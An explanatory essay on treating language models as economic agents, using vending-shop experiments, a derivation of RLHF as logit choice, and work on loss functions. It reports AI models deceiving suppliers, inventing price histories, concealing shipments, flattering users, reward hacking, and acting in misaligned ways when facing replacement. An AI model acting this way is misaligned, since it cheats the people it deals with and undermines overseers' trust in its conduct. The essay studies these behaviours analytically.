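# Language models as economic agents: deriving their market behaviour from their objectives

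## Economic agents, language models and the idea of deriving behaviour from objectives

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies now connect such models to email, web browsers and checkout systems and let them order stock, answer customers and set prices. In response, some economists and computer scientists have modelled these programs as economic agents, decision-makers whose choices follow from their information, options and objectives. They use the ordinary method in economics, which is to write down an agent's objective, work out which choice serves it best in the circumstances, and compare that prediction with what the agent does. Even the first step is difficult with a language model, because several different things could count as its objective.

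### A shop run by a model

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The model's instructions, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* reprints, included "Your task is to generate profits" and a warning that the business would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. For about a month the model chose what to stock, searched the web for suppliers, chatted with customers and changed prices.

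Suppose an economist has seen only those instructions. If the shop pays c for an item and q(p) customers buy it at price p, its profit on that item is (p − c) × q(p). The economist can then make some predictions without knowing how the model works. The shop will not knowingly sell below cost, unless doing so brings in other business. It will charge more for whatever sells out quickly, and it will take any offer far above cost. It will give discounts only to people who would otherwise have bought less.

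Most of this failed. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the US, and the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It raised a price because of high demand only once, on a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off even though, as one of them pointed out, they made up about 99% of its customers. The model replied that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

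Part of the problem was incompetence, which better tools could fix. But Anthropic also speculated that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. That explanation is useful to an economist because it adds a second objective alongside profit. The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), gives it some support. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared with newer models, constant access to purchase costs and a rule to check prices before quoting them. The staff also appointed a second model as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

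Later models have erred in the other direction. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine business and scores a model by its final bank balance. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 reached a then-record average of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three newer models each started with $500 and the goal of making as much money as possible. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. None colluded on prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

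The office shop and the simulation differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and success in simulation does not guarantee success outside it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models invent real businesses and compete to make the most profit, one early entrant printed same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Still, the three models in the September test behaved differently despite having the same goal and the same starting money, so telling a model to make a profit does not determine what it will do. This matters because owners already hand over such decisions. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that an AI agent at a San Francisco boutique decides what to sell and how much to charge.

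### What makes something an economic agent

Economists describe an agent by its information, its available actions, its constraints and its preferences. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that a language model used as a consultant fits this description well enough to be worth modelling that way.

A language model's information comes from its training data, the prompt and any outside sources it can consult. Economists formalise an agent's information by listing the possible states of the world and grouping those the agent cannot tell apart. A shopkeeper who does not know whether Friday will be busy or quiet has both states in one group, and has to place one order that covers both. The model's actions are its outputs. Immorlica and colleagues assume that a human user can veto anything with real consequences, whereas the model in the Anthropic shop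 could change a price by itself. That model was constrained by the shop's cash balance and shelf space, and by its inability to do physical work.

Preferences are the contentious part. Immorlica and colleagues hold that training and fine-tuning lead a model to act as though it were maximising something. This is an as-if model, which predicts an agent's choices by treating it as a maximiser, without claiming that it computes a maximum internally. They also distinguish a model's inherent preferences from those induced by a prompt, such as "you are a candy-loving baby". Inherent preferences can affect how far and in what way the model follows the prompt. On this reading, the office shopkeeper got a preference for profit from its prompt and a preference for agreeableness from its training, and it often put agreeableness first.

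Economists have usually treated AI as a technology that lowers costs or supplies information. Immorlica and colleagues point out that their framework includes this view as a special case, in which the agent has trivial preferences. That case covers a spreadsheet, but a program that tends to give answers that please whoever is writing to it has to be modelled with non-trivial preferences.

Four further ideas recur throughout the subject.

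A utility function u assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For a shopkeeper who would rather earn $15 than $5, u(15) > u(5).

When outcomes are uncertain, the standard assumption is that the agent maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(ω) × u(a, ω),

where a is an action and the sum runs over the states ω. If a crate of drinks has an even chance of earning $40 or losing $20, and utility is simply money, stocking it is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = $10, so the shopkeeper stocks it. A shopkeeper with $15 in the bank, who dreads bankruptcy, may refuse the same crate without being any less rational. The utility function is different.

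A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, two sellers run neighbouring vending machines. Both buy the same cola for $1 and can charge $2.50 or $3, and ten customers go to the cheaper machine or split evenly if the prices match. If both sellers charge $3, each earns $10. Either could then cut the price to $2.50, win all ten customers and earn $15. Once both have cut their prices, they earn $7.50 each, and a seller who then went back to $3 alone would earn nothing. In the equilibrium, therefore, both charge $2.50. The $3 price is supracompetitive, meaning that it is higher than the price self-interested players would set in a single round.

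A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have other aims or better information. For example, a shop owner wants profit, but a clerk on an hourly wage may give discounts to avoid arguments. This meaning of "agent" is narrower than the one in "economic agent". Software companies use the word for a program that takes actions as well as producing text. The model in the Anthropic shop was an agent in all three senses.

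### How developers make a language model

Developers first pretrain the model by having it predict each word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text from what came before. The training loss is a numerical penalty that is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that came next, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce it. Nothing in this stage rewards the model for being useful, honest or profitable. The resulting program can continue almost any text, including text in which people haggle, budget and solve economics exercises.

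Developers then train the model to behave like an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A related method, constitutional AI, relies on a written set of principles instead of human judgements of every answer. Most of a model's politeness and readiness to oblige plausibly comes from this training.

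Reinforcement learning on tasks rewards a model based on results rather than opinions about its answers. The model attempts a problem, the attempt is checked (for example, by testing a program it wrote), and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Anthropic suggested that developers could train a model to run a shop this way, rewarding sound business decisions and discouraging it from selling heavy metals at a loss.

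The system prompt comes last. It consists of instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and it does not change the model's internal numbers. The order to generate profits was in a system prompt, so it was given to a model that earlier stages had already shaped towards other ends. Each stage gives an economist a candidate for the objective function, the quantity the agent is modelled as maximising. Choosing among these candidates is the first difficulty in the derivation.

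### Stand-ins for people, and models as themselves

Much of the research that puts language models into economic experiments uses them to study people rather than the models themselves. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, which first circulated in 2023, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) propose using models as simulated people. They call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational actor of economic theory. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so their answers may give a quick and inexpensive indication of what humans would do.

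In a 1986 survey, about 82% of respondents thought it unfair or very unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm. In one experiment, Horton and colleagues put the same question to GPT-4, assigning it political views from socialist to libertarian and varying the new price from $16 to $100. The left-leaning versions always condemned the increase to $20, and the model generally judged larger increases more harshly. These results could help someone plan a survey of people, but they do not show whether GPT-4 would raise the price if it ran the store.

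Horton and colleagues say explicitly that studying the models' own behaviour is a separate and worthwhile project. Hadfield and Koh (2025) make the same distinction in *An Economy of AI Agents*, and want laboratory experiments on AI agents in order to learn about the agents themselves.

Results from one project do not always carry over to the other, because the two have different criteria for success. A simulation of people succeeds when the model's choices match those of humans, and researchers adjust the prompt until they do. In the dictator games that Horton and colleagues ran, where one player decides how much money each of two players receives, a model told that it cared only about equity chose the equitable allocation, and a model told that it was self-interested took the most for itself. With no such instruction, some models maximised the total payout and others tended towards selfishness.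 Researchers simulating people treat this uninstructed behaviour as a starting point to correct, but it may be the experiment's most useful result for a firm about to deploy the model.

The same thing happened with lotteries. When asked what a simple gamble was worth to them, the more capable models mostly gave its expected value, and they reproduced the characteristic human distortions most clearly when the prompt described them as "very bad at math". *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a GPT model scored higher than human subjects on the rationality of its choices about risk, time, food and other people, and infers that such agents may be too rational to generate the anomalies of human markets. This would make them less useful for simulating human markets, but it would make a market of models easier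 to predict, because standard economic theory works best when agents behave as it assumes.

A good match with human data also doesn't show what a model is pursuing. The model may have learned the published study's results in training, or it may be competently playing the character in the prompt. Claims about people still have to be tested on human subjects, as Horton and colleagues stress, while a claim about a model can be tested by running that model in the role and under the instructions it will actually have. But the finding is then established only for that model, which may later be withdrawn, as were the versions of GPT-3 used in the first draft of the *Homo silicus* paper.

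### Whether standard models can be reused

To study the model itself, economists could take an existing theory of consumers or firms and apply it to AI. Hadfield and Koh reject this approach, but they first explain its appeal. Computer scientists build AI agents to achieve objectives given the available actions and information, and economists already describe people the same way. The usual mathematical framework for AI agents, in which a decision-maker acts step by step in a world it only partly observes, is a special case of a problem economists know well. Several experiments had also found that language models made choices consistent with expected utility maximisation, and some of the models' departures from it looked like familiar human biases.

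Hadfield and Koh weighed this against the thin evidence. Other researchers had disputed that models have stable preferences, and few had studied whether models hold stable beliefs or update them sensibly. Tests also cast doubt on models' competence. On a 2024 test of strategic reasoning, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing, and on profit-maximisation problems in a 2025 test, almost every model barely beat chance. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models that now make thousands of dollars in simulated businesses. Hadfield and Koh expected such results to become outdated, and gave the speed of technical change as another reason for caution.

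Their argument about markets has held up better. Suppose people use AI shoppers that slightly misunderstand what their owners want. In a large market, if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, they cancel and prices still reflect what people want. But if many shoppers run on one model with a slight bias towards one marketplace, the mistakes add up and bias prices. An error too small to notice in one purchase can therefore have a large effect on the market equilibrium.

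The deepest objection is Hadfield and Koh's conclusion that, although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They compare specifying a reward to writing a contract, since neither can cover every situation. People fill the gaps in contracts with shared norms, but how an AI agent fills the gaps in its reward depends on its training, in ways its developers cannot fully foresee. In one experiment Hadfield and Koh cite, researchers fine-tuned a model to put security flaws into code, and the model then advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

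Even the first half of that sentence is a substantial assumption. Developers optimise a model during training, but the finished model does not necessarily maximise anything when it runs. The as-if approach is compatible with this. Horton and colleagues, drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, argue that one can study an artefact without knowing its inner workings so long as one can view it as trying to maximise something within its constraints.

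To predict a model's behaviour, the economist has to fix its objective in advance, from what the developers rewarded or from the instructions in the prompt, and derive the prices before the shop opens. If the economist can choose the objective afterwards, it can be made to fit any outcome. The shopkeeper that gave away a tungsten cube could be described as maximising customers' delight, and the one that cheated its suppliers as maximising its bank balance, but neither description would have helped the owner predict what the shopkeeper would do.

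## How a training objective becomes a rule for choosing

An economist who wants to fix a language model's objective in advance has five candidates: the pretraining loss, the reward learned from human comparisons, the reward for completing tasks, the goal stated in the prompt, and the developer's commercial aim. These imply different behaviour. For the learned reward, a short derivation gives the probability of each answer, in the form of a choice rule that economists have used for decades.

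### Five candidate objectives

Pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, so this objective should lead the model to imitate that text. Given a supplier's email thread that ends with a low offer, a pretrained model will accept, refuse or haggle about as often as suppliers do in similar threads.

Training on the learned reward should make a model favour, among several plausible answers, the kind that people marked as better. Training on the task reward should make a model better at producing whatever the checker accepts, including any shortcut the checker fails to catch. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why errors in these two rewards have different causes. When a program checks the answers, bad answers are rewarded because someone specified the check wrongly. When people judge the answers,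 a bias in the reward reflects a bias in their preferences, so even a reward model that learned those preferences perfectly would have it.

The goal in the prompt predicts which outcome a model will work towards in a particular deployment, and the owner can change that goal in seconds. It predicts less reliably how the model will pursue the outcome. The three vending models had identical instructions but deceived suppliers in different ways.

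The developer's commercial aim is the most remote of the five. The usual training stages do not reward a model for each subscription sold. The aim influences the model through the staff who decide what raters should look for, which tasks to reward and what to write in the system prompt. It is therefore more useful for predicting how one version will differ from the next than for predicting a single answer. Hadfield and Koh also point out that developers can filter a model's output before it reaches the user. An outside observer may be seeing the company's choice as well as the model's.

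### The RLHF problem and its solution

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes out reinforcement learning from human feedback as a problem that economists will recognise. Let x be a prompt and z a complete answer. The base model, meaning the language model as it stood before this stage, gives answer z with probability π₀(z | x), and the reward model gives that answer the score r(x, z). The developer looks for new probabilities π that solve

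maximise E[r(x, z)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over answers drawn from π. The first term is the average score. The second is a charge for moving away from the base model, and the positive number λ sets its price.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(z) × log(π(z) / π₀(z)).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the base model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The divergence is about 0.09 for a model that gives each answer with probability 0.5, and about 1.20 for a model that always gives the less common answer. It is infinite for a model that puts any probability on an answer the base model would never give.

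To solve the problem, take a single prompt and drop x from the notation. The probabilities have to sum to one, so attach a multiplier η to that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(z) to zero gives

r(z) − λ × (1 + log(π(z) / π₀(z))) + η = 0.

Rearranging for π(z) leaves π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/λ), multiplied by a factor that is the same for every answer and only makes the probabilities sum to one. So

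π(z) = π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/λ).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that this solution, π\*, maximises the objective. The proof rewrites the objective as λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π\*.

Comparing two answers a and b removes Z:

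log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/λ.

This is logit choice, the rule economists use to describe, for instance, how commuters divide between bus and car. In the ordinary version, every option has the same starting weight. Pitis (2026) observes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that the RLHF version is the choice rule of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce with a starting weight for each option, taken from the base model. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

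This formula combines three of the five candidate objectives. Pretraining supplies most of π₀, human comparisons supply r, and the prompt x affects both. An instruction to make a profit changes both the probabilities the base model assigns to answers and the scores the reward model gives them, so the prompt and the training can both help explain what a model does.

### An honest answer and a flattering one

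Suppose a customer asks a model whether a weak business plan is any good, and the model has only two possible answers. The honest one has base probability 0.7 and reward 0.5, while the flattering one has base probability 0.3 and a higher reward, 0.8, because raters enjoyed the praise.

At λ = 1, the honest answer has weight 0.7 × exp(0.5) ≈ 1.15 and the flattering answer has weight 0.3 × exp(0.8) ≈ 0.67, so the probability of the flattering answer is 0.67/1.82, or about 0.37. At λ = 0.1, the exponents become 5 and 8 and the weights become about 104 and 894, which raises the probability of the flattering answer to about 0.90. The two answers are equally likely when λ is about 0.35.

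Even at λ = 0.1, the model does not always flatter, because a mixture of answers scores slightly higher on the objective. Always flattering would give a reward of 0.8 minus a penalty of 0.12, for a total of 0.68. The mixture has an average reward of only 0.77, but its penalty is 0.08, for a total of 0.69. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) draws this contrast in general terms, noting that with the KL term the optimal policy stays random and can still give any answer that the base model could give.

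The result also depends on the base model. If the base model had flattered only 1% of the time, the same rewards at λ = 0.1 would raise flattery to about 17%, not 90%. Two companies that train different base models on identical human judgements could therefore sell models that behave differently.

Doubling both λ and every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so, as Pitis notes, one can infer only their ratio from a model's choices. An economist who observes a model flattering 90% of the time cannot tell whether λ and the reward for flattery are both high or both low.

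A well-known weakness of logit choice is that the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Ordinary logit gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, although there are only two distinct responses. In the RLHF version, the result depends on the base model. If the base model gave the ten paraphrases half the probability in total, equal rewards would leave them with half. The problem can still enter earlier, when the reward model learns from comparisons, because the usual method assumes the same independence. Pitis cites work showing that near-duplicates among the candidates can lead a reward model to rank answers wrongly.

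### When training on a reward helps

Gans uses the formula to ask when a developer should build preferences into a model by RLHF, and when it is better to leave the base model unchanged and select among its answers.

RLHF clearly helps if the reward is accurate and stays accurate. Suppose r equals an answer's true quality q, the probability that the user would find it acceptable. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that rises with q, which shifts probability from worse answers to better ones. The chance that an answer exceeds any given standard therefore rises or stays the same, and everyone who prefers better answers gains, whatever the value of λ. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the reward equals true quality.

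Users may differ in how much they value qualities such as brevity and thoroughness, while the developer trains the model on one weighting of them. As λ falls, the model puts almost all its probability on the single best answer under that weighting, even when a user has other priorities. Gans compares this model with an idealised system that first learns the user's priorities and then picks the best answer from everything the base model could have produced. For small enough λ, the idealised system does strictly better on average.

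However, the theorem assumes that system can search without using time or money. If the base model gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, finding it takes about 10,000 attempts, and Gans accepts that RLHF can be the better choice when sampling is slow or expensive. The theorem also holds the prompt fixed. A user who wants a thorough answer can ask for one in the prompt, and a good reward model will then score thorough answers higher. The loss of flexibility therefore applies to differences between users that their prompts do not reveal.

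The last result concerns a reward that is partly wrong. Gans writes it as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where s is some feature that raters liked but that has no necessary connection with quality. In his example α is 0.6 and the model has three possible answers:

| Answer | Base probability | True quality q | Irrelevant feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
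| Bad but appealing | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The highest reward goes to the worst answer, so as λ approaches zero the language model gives that answer every time, and average quality falls from the base model's 0.743 to 0.4. A developer who checked the reward model only on typical output would miss this problem, because reward tends to rise with quality across the base model's answers.

Between those two figures, the formula with the example's numbers shows average quality first rising as λ falls, to about 0.86 at λ = 0.05, because mild training mainly replaces fair answers with good ones. Quality drops below the base model's level only when λ is below about 0.008, and at 0.005 it is 0.55. A developer who strengthened the training step by step would therefore see quality improve for a long time before it declined. An error in the reward does this damage when the appealing feature is concentrated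 in bad answers, and Gans recommends a larger λ for developers who cannot rule that out. If s were unrelated to q, training would still raise average quality, but more slowly.

### Models as inattentive decision-makers

Economists also derive logit choice from rational inattention, a theory introduced by Christopher Sims in which information is available but takes effort to process. A shopper comparing two phone contracts reads only as much of the small print as the likely saving justifies, and so sometimes picks the worse contract. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, showed that the best strategy for such a person produces choices that follow a generalised logit rule, which depends on the true payoffs and the person's prior beliefs. The probability of an action is proportional to how often the person takes it overall, multiplied by the exponential of its payoff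 divided by the effort of processing one unit of information, measured in the same units as the payoff.

The formula has the same form as the one for RLHF, with the shopper's habitual frequencies in place of the base model's. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) explains that the decision-maker also chooses these overall frequencies optimally, whereas RLHF takes the base model's frequencies as given from earlier training. If one phone company became reliably cheaper, an inattentive shopper would come to favour it by default, but a base model would keep its old tendencies until someone retrained it.

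Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) apply the theory directly to language models in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*. Their agent first chooses how accurately to observe the world, maximising expected utility minus the cost of information. It then receives an observation, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. They motivate the model by comparing rational inattention with self-attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives different weights to different parts of its input.

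The comparison is loose because self-attention weights do not by themselves show that a model is trading accuracy against effort. Jain and Krishnamurthy do identify a real trade-off, since a larger model or a longer input can improve accuracy at greater cost, but the operator who chooses the model usually pays that cost.

Their test uses only observed choices, so it does not rely on the comparison. An analyst records how often the agent takes each action in each state, in at least two environments, and looks for utilities and information costs that satisfy two conditions. First, among the cases where the agent took a given action, no other action would have been better on average. Second, the agent could not have done better, after information costs, by observing in one environment the way it did in another. Such utilities and costs exist if and only if the behaviour is consistent with rational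 inattention.

Jain and Krishnamurthy tried this on a LLaMA-based agent that sorted posts into six levels of hate speech. From 200 pairs of true level and chosen level, they reconstructed utilities that were higher for correct labels than for incorrect ones, and highest for correctly labelling the most toxic posts. There are 36 possible pairs, so each had fewer than six observations on average. The method also admits a set of utility functions, including trivial ones such as complete indifference, and Jain and Krishnamurthy select the one that satisfies the conditions by the widest margin. The result compactly describes how the agent labelled posts, but so far it is weak evidence that the agent was weighing accuracy against the attention needed to achieve it.

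### From the objective to the deployed model

The RLHF derivation describes the best possible result of one stage of training. To conclude that a deployed model acts as if it maximised the reward, an economist also has to assume that training came close to that result, that the reward is what the economist thinks it is, that behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, and that the prompt does not override it.

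Training comes close to the exponential formula only under favourable conditions. The formula assumes the developer can set each answer's probability separately, but real training adjusts shared internal numbers that affect all answers at once. Shapira and colleagues note that the usual algorithms approximate the formula when they run almost to completion on a sufficiently flexible model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the formula an idealised form of this training.

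The direction of the effect has some experimental support. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. They then had a model draft several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of drafts grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often where correction had. Because the experiment selected among drafts instead of retraining the model, it does not test the exponential form.

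The same experiment shows the risk of guessing the reward. Agreement outscored correction on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so an economist who assumed that human feedback rewards flattery would have got the sign of the effect wrong on most of them.

The least secure assumption is that what a model learns in training will carry over to new situations. In a standard example, researchers trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. It had earned full reward throughout training, and nothing in its training record distinguished "get the coin" from "run right". *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar split in language models trained with a correct reward that happened to coincide with the answer's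 position, and the change in behaviour it reports extended to data on which the models had never trained. Economists are familiar with the problem that two objectives can imply the same choices in every observed case but different ones when conditions change. Firms will often use models in conditions that training did not cover.

### Does a model pursue its reward?

Some researchers reject this inference. Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is not in general what a trained agent optimises. He writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever processes led it to notice the rubbish and pick it up, so the robot may learn to tidy without having reward as a goal.

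*When is reward ever the optimization target* credits the main counter-argument to the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A simple training algorithm has no picture of the world and no concept of reward, but it can still produce a model that has both and plans to get as much reward as possible, just as evolution produced people who can plan without being able to plan itself. This shows that training can create reward-seekers, but not how often it does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several related motivations are at least roughly as plausible as reward-seeking, so evidence against one of them does not leave reward-seeking as the only alternative.

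Turner argues in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that models cheating on tasks to get a higher score does not show that they want reward. Even a written chain of reasoning about how to get more reward is ambiguous, because a model might write it either because it wants reward or because it wants to complete the task and treats the score as a sign of success. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct test, which gives models contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. A reward-seeker should behave differently when these beliefs change, and a model with some other aim should not.

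Much of economic prediction doesn't depend on whether an agent wants reward or has merely acquired profitable habits. An as-if model of a pricing agent only needs to predict its prices correctly, and both kinds of agent may set the same prices. The two behave differently when an agent can raise its reward without doing better work. If it found that it could edit the sales record from which its score was calculated, an agent that wants reward would edit the record, while one acting from habit would go on setting prices.

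A simpler objection to the as-if account is that a deployed model receives no reward. Its weights are normally frozen, so nothing it earns in a shop can change them. The account still holds, because the choice rule is stored in the weights and freezing them preserves it. But we can't then assume, as economists usually do, that the agent will respond when incentives change. A clerk who starts to earn commission may sell harder the same week, whereas a change to the model's reward has no effect in the shop until the next round of training. The owner can mention a commission in the prompt, but how the model responds will depend on what it learned earlier about such words.

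Another objection, which follows from the importance of the prompt, is that a language model has no objective of its own and instead imitates characters who do. Its training text includes the words of misers, philanthropists, careful accountants and swindlers. On this view, a utility function belongs to whichever character the prompt calls up. This would also cast doubt on some apparent evidence of hidden goals. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, cite simulations in which models facing replacement behaved in misaligned ways, and argue that models can acquire goals that nobody explicitly gave them. But a model might behave the same way if it were only continuing a familiar kind of story about a machine under threat.

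The logit formula can accommodate part of this objection, since π₀ and r both depend on the prompt, and RLHF can be understood as making one obliging character much more likely than the rest. But the formula does not provide a single set of preferences that holds across prompts. A researcher can test whether a model has one by keeping the payoffs fixed, changing only the character that the prompt describes, and checking whether the choices stay the same. If they do not, preferences estimated when the model is prompted to act as a cautious accountant will not predict how it behaves when prompted to run a shop.

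## The training loss as an incentive to learn

The logit formula describes how a model chooses among answers, given what it has learned. But the training objective also affects what the model learns, and an objective that leads to good choices can lead to poor learning. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Misaligned by Design* about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, for example, chest X-rays into those with and without pneumonia. In their model, a designer picks a loss function as an employer picks a pay scheme. The machine then learns how likely each category is and chooses what to report.

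The comparison with pay is another as-if model, since a classifier does not want a low loss. But training does little to make the classifier distinguish two kinds of X-ray if doing so would barely lower the loss, and in that sense the incentive to learn the difference is weak.

Suppose a hospital regards a missed case of pneumonia as 99 times worse than a false alarm. Engineers commonly build such a judgement into training by multiplying the loss on pneumonia cases by 99. They also weight rare categories so that the classifier does not ignore them. The reasoning behind this, which Autor and colleagues call the aligned learning premise, is that a model trained on the human's objective should perform best by that objective, but in their tests it did not.

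### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

The alternative is to train the classifier to report true probabilities and apply the hospital's costs afterwards. This requires a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the classifier reports the true probability. Two such rules are common. The log score is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability of an event and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

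If the true chance of pneumonia is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30 (lower is better). If the score used the absolute difference between the report and the outcome instead of its square, reporting 70% would give 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30, so that rule would train a classifier to overstate probabilities like this one. A language model's pretraining loss is the log score applied to the next fragment of text.

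A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the X-rays it rates at 10% show pneumonia. The hospital can then use the probability, q, to decide whether to raise the alarm. The hospital's expected loss is 1 − q if it raises the alarm and 99q if it stays silent, so it should raise the alarm whenever q is above 1%.

### What a weight of 99 does

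Now put the costs into the training loss instead. With weight w₁ on pneumonia and w₀ on its absence, a classifier that reports p when the true probability is q has an expected loss of

−w₁ × q × log p − w₀ × (1 − q) × log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives w₁q/p = w₀(1 − q)/(1 − p), and hence the optimal report:

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

At weights of 99 to 1, the classifier should report a true probability of 1% as 50%, 10% as about 92%, and 50% as 99%. A hospital that raises the alarm whenever the report exceeds 50% will then act whenever the true probability exceeds 1%, as its costs require, so the weights give the right incentive to choose.

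Unequal weights in the loss can weaken the incentive to learn, because once they push the reported probabilities close to 100%, better information hardly changes the reports. Suppose the weights are 1.98 for pneumonia and 0.02 for its absence, a ratio of 99 to 1 with the same average as in the unweighted loss. Suppose also that learning to recognise a certain shadow on the X-ray would let the model revise the probability of pneumonia from 50% to either 30% or 70%, with equal chances. This would lower the expected log loss by 0.082 without the weights but by only 0.003 with them, which makes the incentive to learn about 25 times smaller.

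The effect reverses at very low probabilities. A feature that moves the probability from 1% to either zero or 2% lowers the loss by 0.0070 without weights and 0.0087 with them. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights strengthen the marginal incentive at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training could conceivably be best where early learning is very easy. The theory alone does not determine which kind of training is better.

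### X-rays, cats and maple trees

Autor and colleagues compared two ways of training the same network. In weighted training, the loss gave one category 99 times the weight of any other. In the alternative, they trained the network without weights and then converted its probabilities with the formula above, extended to many categories. They judged both by the weighted loss on test images, which is the quantity that weighted training is designed to reduce.

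For the X-rays, they used 91,324 images and a neural network with 121 layers, emphasising each of four diagnoses in turn. A fifth version weighted every category by its rarity. For everyday photographs, they used a transformer with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections with 10 and 100 categories, and emphasised the hardest category in each. They ran each regime five times per weighting and took the best result each run reached during training. The table shows the averages.

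| Emphasised category | Loss, weighted training | Loss, unweighted then adjusted | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| All X-ray categories, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
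| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

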